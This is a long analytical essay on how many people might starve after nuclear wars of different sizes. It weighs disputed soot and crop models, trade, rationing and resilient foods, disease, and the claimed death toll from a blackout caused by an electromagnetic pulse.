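Several omissions make the estimates too high. Farmers in the model plant the same crops in the same places, and don't switch to hardier varieties, build greenhouses or move to land that stays warm enough. People in the model also don't grow seaweed or mushrooms, or make protein from bacteria. The study leaves out fish from rivers and lakes too, but these are only about 7% of the world's fish production.

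Other omissions make the estimates too low. The estimates assume that farmers keep their normal supplies of fuel and fertiliser and always have enough water for irrigation. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and the stronger ultraviolet light that would follow damage to the ozone layer. It treats winter wheat like spring wheat, though winter wheat grows through colder months. The count covers only calories, so it includes people with enough grain but too little protein among the fed.

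Deaths early in the war could raise or lower the estimate, since there would be fewer people to feed but also fewer to grow food.

The models have had limited testing. Xia and colleagues used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and ran the climate simulation only once for each war above 5 Tg. For 5 Tg, their crop model predicts smaller losses than the average of six others, so it may underestimate losses. Researchers built most crop models for today's climate or a warmer one. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), a submission to the UN's scientific panel on nuclear war, points out that nobody has calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Trials in growth chambers have begun but are not finished. The submission also notes that many studies rely on the same underlying climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker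 evidence than it looks.

Some results for single countries are hard to believe. In the Gambia, the simulated harvest rises by 843% after the largest war, and nobody there is without food. Haiti's harvest more than quintuples with 16 Tg. According to the supplement, the crop model grows almost nothing in some dry tropical areas in a normal climate, so a small improvement there is a very large percentage increase. These countries are too small to affect the world total much, but the same problem affects land along the border between India and Pakistan, and it may explain part of Pakistan's unlikely gain. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that national figures don't show differences between regions that grow different crops.

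The effect of these omissions depends on the size of the war. After the largest war, 80% of the people in the model are without food, so further crop losses could add at most 1.4 billion people to that number, while new foods could in principle save far more. After the smallest, the cold destroys only about 7% of the harvest, and a shortage of fertiliser or fuel could easily do more damage. SCOPE's scientists estimated that losing such supplies after a large nuclear war could cut harvests by up to half, even without any cooling.

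## How much soot would reach the upper atmosphere?

The amount of soot that burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere is among the least certain numbers in the famine calculation. Two groups have modelled the smallest of the India–Pakistan wars, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their co-workers find that the fires would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world for more than a decade. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory finds a slight cooling that lasts a few years.

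### From fuel to soot

The National Academies split the soot that a fire produces into four factors:

Soot produced = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Fuel here means anything that can burn, from roof beams to sofas. Toon's group estimates it from the number of residents, assuming 11 tonnes per person in rich countries and half as much in India and Pakistan. Hess (2020) compares the two groups' work in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* and reports that Toon's group also assumes each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima.

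In a district with 40,000 people per square kilometre, 5.5 tonnes of fuel per person comes to 220 kg per square metre. A hundred bombs would burn 1,300 square kilometres, containing 286 million tonnes of fuel. If all of it burned and each kilogram gave off 20 grams of soot, the fires would produce 5.7 Tg. Toon's group assumes that rain forming in the smoke soon removes 20%, which leaves 4.6 Tg, close to the published 5 Tg.

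Because the factors multiply, moderate doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the result.

| What changes | Soot produced (Tg) | Left after early rain (Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the calculation above) | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Fires spread over twice the area | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Half of the fuel burns | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Each kilogram gives 7.7 g of soot, a recommended figure for burning buildings | 2.2 | 1.8 |
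| Cities hold only as much fuel as Hiroshima did, about 39 kg per square metre | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Smoke stays low and rain removes 78% | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Half of the fuel burns, at 7.7 g per kilogram, with Hiroshima's fuel | 0.19 | 0.16 |

A hundred cities like the Hiroshima of 1945 would yield less than a fifth of the usual estimate of 5 Tg of soot. That estimate depends on modern South Asian cities holding several times as much fuel as Hiroshima did.

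Soot cools the world for years only if it reaches the stratosphere. In the troposphere, the layer below where weather happens, rain washes most particles out within a week or so. The stratosphere is too dry for rain, so particles stay there for years. Over India and Pakistan, the boundary between the two layers is 16 to 19 km up, higher than the heat of most fires would carry their smoke. But black soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air.

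Robock and his colleagues applied this idea to a small nuclear war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007). An anonymous referee wrote in an *Interactive comment* (2007) on the paper that the lofting "completely governs the result".

### Two simulations of one war

In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) placed 5 Tg of soot in a climate model instead of simulating the fires. They put it at heights between about 9 and 13.5 km, guided by earlier simulations of smoke from the bombing of Hamburg in 1943 and from a Canadian wildfire in 2001. Within a couple of weeks, 60% to 70% of the soot had reached the stratosphere, where it took 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount. In the simulation, average surface temperatures dropped to their lowest in 1,000 years, and growing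 seasons shortened by up to 40 days.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018), the Los Alamos team, simulated the explosion and the fire as well as the climate. As employees of a weapons laboratory, they were reluctant to target a foreign city, so they used a suburb of Atlanta with roughly 10 kg of fuel per square metre. The fires of the whole war produced 3.7 Tg of soot. Most of it stayed below 9 km, where rain removed 78% within two months. The effect on global temperature was distinguishable from normal variation only in the first five years, and it was greatest in the far north.

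The team then put 5 Tg of soot into its climate model at 9 to 13 km, as Mills and colleagues had done, and got similar cooling. Both groups use versions of the same model, so they hardly disagree about what soot does once it is high up.

The two soot totals, 5 Tg and 3.7 Tg, are similar despite very different estimates of how much fuel burned and how much of it became soot. The Los Alamos team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which the National Academies treat as a kilogram of soot per kilogram of fuel. At that rate, each simulated fire burned about 37,000 tonnes of fuel, compared with 2.9 million tonnes per bomb in the calculation above.

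The team later said that this assumption had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, which would cut 3.7 Tg to between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg. The correction also implies 10 to 100 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, a range that includes the 20 grams Toon's group uses. The two groups disagree mainly about how much fuel would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

### Objections and replies

In a 2019 critique, which Hess summarises, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen said that the Los Alamos study had simulated the wrong kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of rising air that pulls wind inwards from all sides, and nearly everything inside burns. Engineers put the minimum fuel for a firestorm at about 40 kg per square metre. Robock's team calculated that the Atlanta suburb had 1.4 kg per square metre in the 13 square kilometres nearest the explosion and 9.1 kg per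 square metre over the whole simulated area. They also objected that the simulation used dry, stable air, which holds smoke down, and covered only 40 minutes of burning.

Reisner and colleagues (2019) conceded in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete. When they raised the fuel load in their fire model from 10 to 40 kg per square metre, the soot roughly doubled. Raising it to 720 kg increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire used up the oxygen near the ground faster than fresh air could flow in.

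This is the strongest point on the Los Alamos side. Toon's method calculates soot in proportion to fuel, so if 72 times as much fuel gives only six times as much soot, the method greatly overstates the soot from the densest districts.

Reisner and colleagues' defense of their short simulation is weaker. They say that light materials such as paper burn first and send up most of the smoke that can reach great heights. But according to the National Academies, the Hamburg fire was fiercest two to three hours after the bombing, and Hiroshima's followed a similar course. A simulation that stops at 40 minutes would miss the peak of both.

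Concrete also supports the Los Alamos case less than it might seem, because concrete buildings contain things that burn. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, found an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor, and a survey of offices in Islamabad found 32 kg. If four-storey buildings with 30 kg per square metre of floor covered half the land, a district would hold 60 kg per square metre of ground. That would be enough for a firestorm but only about a quarter of the 220 kg in the calculation above. Much of it might also lie under rubble and burn slowly or not at all.

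### Fuel and moisture

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on the amount of fuel. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated single smoke plumes with a weather model and fed the results into a climate model. When each square metre held 160 kg of fuel and all of it burned, the war cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, according to ZME Science. With 10 kg, as in the Atlanta suburb, the soot stayed low, rain soon removed it, and the climate hardly changed.

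Moisture also affects how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Tarshish and Romps (2022), Wagman's team and others have found that water vapour condensing in a smoke plume gives off heat, which can raise the plume by several kilometres. According to the National Academies, halving the moisture in the air in Wagman's simulations greatly reduced the height the smoke reached. The dry air that Reisner's team used therefore favours a low plume. But condensing water also makes rain, and Reisner's team argues that this could wash out more than the 20% of soot that Mills and colleagues assume. Models of plume rise still handle soot and cloud droplets poorly, so nobody can say which effect would be larger.

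Mills and colleagues simulated the war starting in January and in May, and the season made little difference. That test can't settle the question of moisture, because both runs started with the soot already at 9 km or higher.

### What real fires show

Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. Nagasaki's fire covered about a quarter of the area that Hiroshima's did, probably because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn. According to the National Academies, most climate studies still assume that every explosion would start a mass fire, which is unlikely. The minimum fuel load for a firestorm, 40 kg per square metre, is also weakly supported, since it comes from a single estimate for Hiroshima.

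The Hamburg firestorm is the best evidence for Toon's group. Researchers estimate that its smoke rose 9 to 12 km, about the heights Mills and colleagues assumed for their soot. But Hamburg had about 156 kg of fuel per square metre, four times as much as Hiroshima, and incendiary bombs left more buildings standing than a nuclear blast would.

Observations of wildfires have confirmed that sunlight can lift smoke. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 as it rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020. The National Academies estimate that about 28% of the smoke from those fires reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error nearly as large as the estimate. Dividing their central estimate for the stratosphere (1.1 Tg) by the one for the ground (7.5 Tg) gives only 15%. Both shares are well below the 80% of soot that Toon's group assumes would survive the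 first rain, though many of the Australian fires were too weak to send smoke into the stratosphere.

Wildfire smoke also contains less black carbon than city smoke would, but nobody has established how much less. Only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was black carbon, and the rest was organic material, which absorbs less sunlight. Around 0.03 Tg of black carbon therefore reached the stratosphere, less than a hundredth of what Toon's group expects from the war. Some nuclear war studies treat smoke from a war as pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer than a mixture.

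The height soot reaches matters as much as its quantity. Wildfires worldwide emit about 2 to 4 Tg of black carbon every year, nearly as much as the simulated war, but they do not cause a global winter because most of it stays in the lower atmosphere.

For 100 small bombs, the evidence is consistent with anywhere from a few tenths of a teragram (Tg) to about 5 Tg of soot reaching the stratosphere. The 5 Tg figure looks like a high estimate rather than a central one, because it requires fuel-rich cities, near-complete burning and smoke that rises well. More soot is possible if fires spread widely or burn a lot of oil and plastic. Oil burned after the Deepwater Horizon spill gave off 39 to 53 grams of soot per kilogram.

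Even if the estimate of 150 Tg of soot for the largest war were ten times too high, more than 900 million people could still be without food. If the estimate for a small war were ten times too high, nearly all the deaths predicted from the cooling could be avoided, which would lower the expected number of famine deaths.

### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies reviewed the evidence at the request of the US Congress and published their report in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It judged that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well, but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would react. Uncertainty accumulates at each step, so any estimate of famine is affected by uncertainty about targets, fuel, soot, smoke height and crops. The committee concluded that nobody can yet precisely predict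 the outcome of any particular nuclear war.

Fuel is poorly mapped even in rich countries. In Washington, D.C., estimates run from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on the district, but Toon's group uses 11 tonnes for the whole developed world. Figures for soot per kilogram of fuel come mostly from small test fires, and in the 1980s SCOPE's *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust* warned that laboratory results might not apply to burning cities. Nobody has measured how rain removes soot from the smoke of a nuclear fire.

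According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said when the report came out that only larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world. They said the outcome of smaller wars would depend on the circumstances. Their view is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it fits the evidence from fires.

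In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff criticises the report for never acknowledging that a nuclear war could cause a climate catastrophe, and for leaving smoke modelling to the secretive nuclear weapons establishment. The complaint about secrecy is partly fair, because the committee wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons programme and funded the Los Alamos study, to coordinate the research. But the committee also asks the agency to involve civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation and to pay for independent researchers.

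### What would settle the dispute

Little of the research the committee recommended has begun. In the abstract for *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, a CISAC lecture at Stanford on 13 October 2026, Toon wrote that no federal agency had developed a research programme. He listed three kinds of useful data: satellite measurements of the type and volume of buildings, to estimate fuel; measurements of smoke from burning buildings; and aircraft data on wildfire smoke, to show how it rises. Toon still expects environmental damage and social breakdown to kill perhaps ten times as many people as the explosions.

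A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027, in the first UN study of its kind since 1988. The members listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* include people from both sides of the soot dispute. Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos co-wrote the reply to Robock, and Georgiy Stenchikov co-wrote Robock's 2007 paper. China voted for the panel, while Russia, France and Britain voted against it. In April 2026 the panel was still consulting governments and campaigners, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The panel can compare the existing studies and point out where they differ, but it would need new measurements to decide between them.

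The National Academies recommend that several teams run different models on identical inputs, as climate scientists do, and compare the results. For soot, the most informative comparison would begin with past fires. Reisner's team has been unable to produce a firestorm in simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago. Either modern cities do not burn that way or the model cannot produce a firestorm at all. Running it on Hiroshima and Hamburg, which had firestorms, and on Nagasaki, which did not, would show which explanation is right. Toon's group, which assumes that a firestorm forms, would have to pass the same test with a model that simulates the fire.

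Teams whose models passed could then simulate the same Indian or Pakistani city, with the same surveyed fuel and moist air. They would still need to know how much of a collapsed concrete building burns and how much soot it gives off. To find out, researchers could knock down furnished concrete buildings, set fire to the rubble and measure the smoke. If most of the contents failed to burn, 100 small bombs could not produce close to 5 Tg of soot. If the rubble burned almost completely and gave off about 20 grams of soot per kilogram, the Los Alamos team would lose its main reason for expecting so little soot.

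## Could trade, stored food and new foods prevent the famine?

Xia and colleagues' best-known figures assume that food trade stops and each country eats only what it grows. A much less quoted calculation in the same paper assumes that the whole world shares its food equally. With 5 Tg of soot, everyone would have enough for a normal active life, even if farmers kept feeding grain to animals and households kept wasting a fifth of their food. With 16 Tg, halving that waste would leave enough for everyone. With 47 Tg, everyone would have enough only if people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted no food at home.

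If trade stops, the same 47 Tg of soot leaves about 2.5 billion people without food. Part of that gap comes from the extra feed grain and the saved waste, but in the smaller wars most of it comes from how food is distributed between countries. With 16 Tg of soot and half of the feed grain going to people, the world has about 2,690 kcal per person a day, or roughly 2,150 after household waste. That is about 13% more than the 1,911 kcal a person needs in this model, yet 926 million people have nothing to eat because they live in countries that grow too little.

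Equal sharing would not be enough after the largest war. With 150 Tg of soot, the same calculation gives about 650 kcal per person a day, a third of what people need, even if nobody wastes food. Preventing famine would then require finding much more food, whereas after a smaller war it would mostly require getting food to the people who lack it.

### Would farmers and markets adjust?

Farmers respond to prices, which Xia and colleagues' model leaves out. *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (Hochman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes that response in a model of the world economy, though only for the 5 Tg war. In that model, the world's food supply falls by a few per cent if trade keeps working, and by several times as much if exporting countries keep their harvests at home.

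In an earlier draft, Hochman and colleagues (2021) explain how markets absorb the shock. On average, their seven crop models predict that maize yields drop by 13% and soybean yields by 19% in the first year. Prices rise, so farmers put more land, labour and fertiliser into the crops that have become scarce. Land accounts for only about 16% of the cost of growing crops, so extra labour and fertiliser can make up for much of the land's lost productivity. Less than a fifth of the loss in yields carries through to production, and the maize harvest is only about 1% smaller in the second to fifth years. Part of the loss shifts to fruit and vegetables, whose production shrinks by more than maize production even though the model does not assume that the cold harms them.

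That is probably too optimistic. The model assumes that farmers switch crops instantly and at no cost, that they always have the seeds and knowledge they need, that nobody hoards, and that trade continues as before the war. Hochman and colleagues say the early switching may be unrealistically large, and in some of their scenarios they could not rule out a collapse of the global food system. When they used a simpler model of supply and demand, with no trade, a 21.9% loss of American maize yields still cut production by 18.2%. The National Academies also warn that such economic models assume economies stay close to equilibrium, which suits gradual climate change far better than a sudden war.

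Hochman and colleagues treat the crop models and the economic model as upper and lower bounds on lost production, which is sensible as long as farmers can still get fuel and fertiliser. But according to *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, disruption to trade and to supplies of fertiliser, fuel and machinery could cut staple crop production by up to 40%.

### Would countries keep trading?

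Governments have restricted food exports in much milder crises. They did so with rice in 2007 and 2008, with various foods early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and again in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, as Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) recount in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*. They feared high prices at home, although world harvests over the past century have never fallen more than a few per cent short of expectations. A larger shortfall would give them a much stronger reason to restrict exports. Rivers and colleagues think that bans by a few big exporters could spread to most countries.

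But none of those crises stopped the food trade altogether. Australia and Argentina would probably still have surpluses after a nuclear war, and a country with full stores might send food early in return for later deliveries. Xia and colleagues' assumption that every country would rely entirely on its own food is therefore an extreme case too.

Trade would shrink even without bans, because harvests would fall most in northern exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice as a network and found that it copes with minor disruptions but not major ones. After a sudden loss of sunlight, many countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports, according to Jehn and colleagues' summary.

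Sea ice might also close ports. Existential Crunch points out that the projected ice would reach several of the world's most important ports, but this comes from comparing one study's list of ports with another study's map of ice, and nobody has modelled the effect on shipping. The same review found almost no research on how countries could keep trading and cooperating after a nuclear war. For a small war, that is the most important question about famine that researchers could study without learning more about soot.

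### Bengal and Britain

Even when a country has enough food in total, people can starve because they can't afford it. The 1943 Bengal famine killed about 3% to 5% of the province's roughly 60 million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

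The price of rice in Calcutta more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Traders and better-off households held on to stocks because they expected prices to rise further. Other Indian provinces restricted grain exports, and the government gave priority to feeding Calcutta, where workers in war industries got subsidised rice. Landless labourers, fishermen and craftsmen in the countryside starved because they could no longer afford enough rice.

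Sen's critics, among them the historian Mark Tauger, say that a fungal disease ruined far more of the 1942 rice crop than the official statistics show. They may well be right, since officials estimated harvests crudely. But a bad harvest in one province need not have killed millions. Relief came late, and the British war cabinet sent only part of the grain that officials in India requested.

The famine models assume that food is shared almost ideally within each country, but in the Bengal famine people got food according to what they could pay. If that happened after a nuclear war, people could starve even in countries where the models predict that no one would go without food.

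Britain did much better in the same war, although it had relied heavily on imported food. Farmers switched from cash crops and livestock to staple crops, and they gave milk priority over meat. The government controlled prices and rationed food, and the poorest people ate better than they had in peacetime, though Rivers and colleagues note that more imported meat may also have helped. But Britain never faced anything like a nuclear winter. Ships kept bringing food across the Atlantic, and the government never had to ration bread during the war.

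Rationing can share out a shortage fairly, but people still starve if too little food arrives, as happened in the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45. Dutch farmers had also switched to staples, and the country had a working ration system, but the German occupiers blocked food shipments to the western cities, and then the canals froze. Official rations fell below 1,000 kcal a day, and about 20,000 people died.

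### Making existing food last

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that develops plans for this kind of famine, has done most of the research on the largest war. Rivers and most of the co-authors worked there, so they have some stake in showing that planning would help. Using Xia and colleagues' crop losses for 150 Tg, they worked out how best to use the available food, month by month for ten years, first for each country alone and then for the world as a single market. They report the share of people who could have 2,100 kcal a day in the leanest month if everyone else got nothing.

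They tested three ways of making existing food go further:

- "Simple savings" are changes that high prices would bring about with little planning. Producers stop turning food crops into biofuel after six months, farmers stop giving animals most food that people could eat after a year, and waste falls from 24–29% of production to 6–10%.
- "Rationing" means holding back stored grain, early harvests and preserved meat for the coldest years.
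- "People first" means that no edible crops go to animals or biofuel in any month when people would otherwise fall below 2,100 kcal.

| Response to 150 Tg of soot | Share of people with enough food | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| No trade, crops used much as now | 15% | 6.6 billion |
| No trade, simple savings | 29% | 5.5 billion |
| No trade, simple savings and rationing | 37% | 4.9 billion |
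| No trade, simple savings, rationing and people first | 51% | 3.8 billion |
| No trade, all three and new foods | 68% | 2.5 billion |
| Trade, simple savings | 52% | 3.7 billion |
| Trade, simple savings, rationing and people first | 69% | 2.4 billion |
| Trade, all three and new foods | 109% | none |

The last column is each share multiplied by the 2020 population of 7.7 billion. The figures are a model's estimates of people without food, and they do not subtract the 360 million people whom the weapons would already have killed.

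Without trade or any new kind of food, better use of crops and stores raises the share of people with enough to eat from 15% to 51%. The 15% figure rests on the very bleak assumption that animals and biofuel plants would go on consuming grain while most people starved. Reaching 51% would take very good government. Farmers and fuel producers might find it profitable to go on using grain as usual for the first 6 to 12 months, so giving people first claim on grain would probably require a law prepared before the war.

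Rationing also depends on countries emptying their stores, including the grain they normally keep in case the next harvest is poor. If they kept that reserve, simple savings and rationing would feed 28% of people instead of 37%. According to Existential Crunch, the world stores only about nine months of food, but the harvests in Xia and colleagues' model are smallest in the third and fourth years.

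Hoarding would drive up prices in the first year and hurt the poor, as it did in Bengal. But the food households hoarded would still be there in the coldest years, so Rivers and colleagues say the overall effect on starvation is uncertain.

### New foods and the time they take

The last step in the ALLFED calculation is to add resilient foods, which people can produce with little sunlight or in the cold. Rivers and colleagues chose five:

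- crops that tolerate cool weather, such as potatoes and sugar beet, moved to the tropics
- seaweed
- sugar made from wood and other plant fibre in converted paper mills
- protein-rich bacteria that feed on natural gas
- crops in simple plastic greenhouses

Without trade, each new food adds between 2 and 6 percentage points to the share of people with enough food, and together they add 17, compared with 40 with trade. Trade makes such a difference because the foods would be produced away from the people who need them. Countries with long coastlines would soon grow more seaweed than their own people could eat, and that surplus is useful only if they can ship it inland.

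The speed of this expansion is the weakest part of the argument. Seaweed farms would have to grow by 2,100 square kilometres a day, using about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what the world made in 2016. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. Moving crops would take about ten months to affect harvests, and would raise yields in the coldest year only from 11% to 17% of normal. The calculation assumes that governments or donors spend $30–300 million on research and pilot plants before the war, and that countries can still trade seeds, fertiliser and other goods besides food.

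A food supply equal to 109% of what people need would leave only a small surplus to cover delays. If the new foods supplied only half of the 40 percentage points that Rivers and colleagues expect, 89% of people would have enough food and about 850 million would have none, even with trade and near-perfect rationing. Some countries would run out of food before the new supplies arrived. Nigeria, for example, has small stores and a late growing season, so without trade it would be short of food within the first six months.

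Switching varieties within a crop would be easier than moving to new crops. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) examines faster-ripening varieties for colder conditions, using maize as a test case. It estimates that yearly maize production could fall by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Ultraviolet light would do the most harm six to eight years after the war, just when harvests should be improving. According to Existential Crunch, this seems to matter only after the most severe wars. It would still make rationing harder, because governments could not count on a steady recovery.

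### Feeding a country with no farms at all

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died overnight and never grew again. This scenario is worse for farming than any modeled nuclear winter, but Richards assumed that nothing else was damaged.

American food stores are smallest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. If people ate 2,100 kcal a day, wasted little and kept all edible crops for themselves, those stores would last 21 to 22 months. In December, after the harvest, they would last almost 70 months. Extra fishing and sugar from wood could add about four months to the September figure.

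To replace farming after that, Richards proposes growing bacteria that feed on natural gas, as companies already do to make animal feed. Supplying all the calories for the United States this way would need more than 700 large factories costing about $530 billion, or 1.9% of a year's national income. They would use about 16% of the country's natural gas and 6% of its electricity. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

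The difficulty is again time. Richards worked on a building schedule with engineers at Synonym Bio, a company that helps finance and develop such factories. The first factory would normally take almost 50 months to build. Richards estimates that an emergency effort could cut this to about 29 months, or to about 22 if engineers had already built a similar one. If the disaster came in September, factories built on the fastest schedule would deliver food in roughly the month that the stores ran out, and Richards doubts that builders could keep to that schedule at hundreds of sites at once.

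This is good evidence that an undamaged industrial country with large food stores could survive a very long agricultural collapse, if the collapse began at a favorable time of year or the country had factory plans ready. It is weak evidence about the United States after the 150 Tg war, because hundreds of warheads would hit American cities and industry. Most other large countries store far less food.

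### How wide is the range for one amount of soot?

With the soot fixed, assumptions about what people do are enough to move the result from nobody to billions.

| Soot | Fewest people without food | Most people without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | None, if the world shares food equally | 409 million, with no trade and animals fed as now |
| 47 Tg | None, if the world also eats all feed crops and households waste nothing | 2.8 billion, with no trade and animals fed as now |
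| 150 Tg | None, if trade continues and every new food arrives on time | 6.6 billion, with no trade and almost no change in how people use crops |

The figures for 5 and 47 Tg come from Xia and colleagues, who used the 2010 population. Those for 150 Tg come from Rivers and colleagues, who used the 2020 population.

How likely each end of the range is depends on the war. After the smallest war, a result near the low end requires only that exporters keep selling and that poor countries can pay or receive aid. In Xia and colleagues' version with trade, fewer people are without food than the bombs would kill. Such an outcome is possible, but past export bans make it doubtful that trade would run so smoothly, and a small shortage can kill several per cent of a population when governments handle it badly, as happened in Bengal.

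After the largest war, both extremes are hard to believe. People would not keep feeding most of the grain to animals while their neighbours starved, and governments that had just fought a nuclear war would be very unlikely to run a worldwide rationing scheme while building greenhouses over an area the size of Mexico. Simple savings without trade leave 5.5 billion people without food. Trade with strict rationing would reduce that to about 2.5 billion, as would new foods without trade. A range of 2.5 to 5.5 billion is more plausible, but it still assumes that factories, power grids and transport work normally in the countries at war. Even 2.5 billion is about seven times the 360 million people the weapons would kill directly.

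## What do the models leave out?

Famine models such as Xia and colleagues' give each person either a full ration or nothing. In real famines, most people eat too little for months, and most of those who die catch an infection first. The models also assume that anyone with enough calories still has clean water, medicines, fuel and electricity, but a nuclear war would cut off these supplies for many people who had enough to eat.

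### Why hungry people die of infections

Disease is often by far the largest cause of death in a famine (Wiggins, Ahmed and colleagues, *Food prices and food crises since 2020*, 2026). An underfed body makes fewer immune cells, and germs get through its skin and gut more easily, so infections that a well-fed child would survive become fatal. Fever burns energy and diarrhoea stops the gut absorbing food, so each illness makes the hunger worse. Families who have sold their belongings to buy food can't pay for treatment, and many end up in crowded camps with dirty water.

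Few death records name malnutrition as the cause. *Public health round-up* (2026), a news digest from the World Health Organization (WHO), reports UN estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024 and that severe acute malnutrition directly caused more than 100,000 of those deaths, or about 2%. The WHO has long estimated that undernutrition contributes to nearly half of all deaths in this age group, which would be more than 2 million. In Somalia, cholera and measles peaked during the droughts of 2017 to 2019 and 2022 to 2024. For the second drought, Ouchtar and colleagues estimate under one of their baselines that young children accounted for 64,500 of the 71,100 excess deaths.

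The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that starvation itself, rather than disease, killed most famine victims in Leningrad and the western Netherlands during the Second World War, because good sanitation and other public health measures held back epidemics. The number of deaths from infection after a nuclear war would depend heavily on whether survivors could keep waterworks and clinics running.

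The WHO estimates that vaccines prevent 3.5 to 5 million deaths a year. Losing them would cause few deaths at first, because most people would still be immune, but measles would return as unvaccinated children were born. During the 2000 famine in Gode, Ethiopia, measles contributed to about a fifth of deaths among children under five.

The National Academies use Haiti to illustrate the danger of losing clean water. An earthquake wrecked water and sewage systems there in 2010, and cholera then killed more than 10,000 people. The example is weaker than it looks, because broken pipes spread a disease only if it is already present, and United Nations peacekeepers had brought the cholera bacterium into the country. The outbreak also began outside the area that the earthquake hit hardest.

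Power cuts also spoil insulin, vaccines and stored blood. About 9 million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes, and most would die within weeks or months without insulin. More than 3 million people depend on dialysis, and most would die within a few weeks without it. If supplies failed everywhere, these two groups alone would add about 12 million deaths.

Infection adds little to the toll among people who have no food at all, because an adult with water but nothing to eat dies in about two months, with or without an illness. It matters among the people whom the models treat as fed, and so matters more in small wars. In Congo in 2006–07, hunger and disease killed about 9.5 more people per 1,000 a year than the African average. At that excess rate, about 13 million more people would die each year among the 1.36 billion who would still have food after the largest war, equal to 0.2% of the 5.3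 billion already without food. If the smallest war caused the same excess among a billion people in poor countries, it would kill about 9.5 million a year, which is within the range of 4 to 17 million people whom the war would leave without food if trade continued. The 13 million and 9.5 million figures are illustrations, since they use a rate measured in a very different war.

Cooling after a nuclear war might reduce malaria, because the parasite develops more slowly in cool mosquitoes. The National Academies cite models suggesting that the 0.5 °C of cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo may have shifted the range of malaria and dengue. But malaria now kills about 600,000 people a year, so a reduction could save at most that many lives a year.

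### Would a long blackout kill most Americans?

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines across a wide area. According to an often-quoted claim, the long blackout that follows would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year.

The estimate that an electromagnetic pulse attack would leave 90% of Americans dead after a year comes from a novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the manuscript and asked whether the figure was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the commission that Congress had set up to study the threat, replied that it was in the correct range, because about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy. Campaigners for a better-protected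 power grid have since quoted 90% as the commission's estimate.

Graham made an educated guess about how many people the land could support without modern industry. The United States did have about 30 million people in 1860, but it was exporting food at the time, so it could have fed more. But its farmers had horses, ploughs and skills that few Americans have now. The guess also assumes that nobody repairs the grid or sends help for a year.

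The longest blackout in American history followed Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left some homes without power for about 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 0.09% of the population. The share in the novel is a thousand times higher. But Puerto Rico's death rate is better treated as a minimum, because ships kept bringing food, fuel and generators, and many people left for the mainland.

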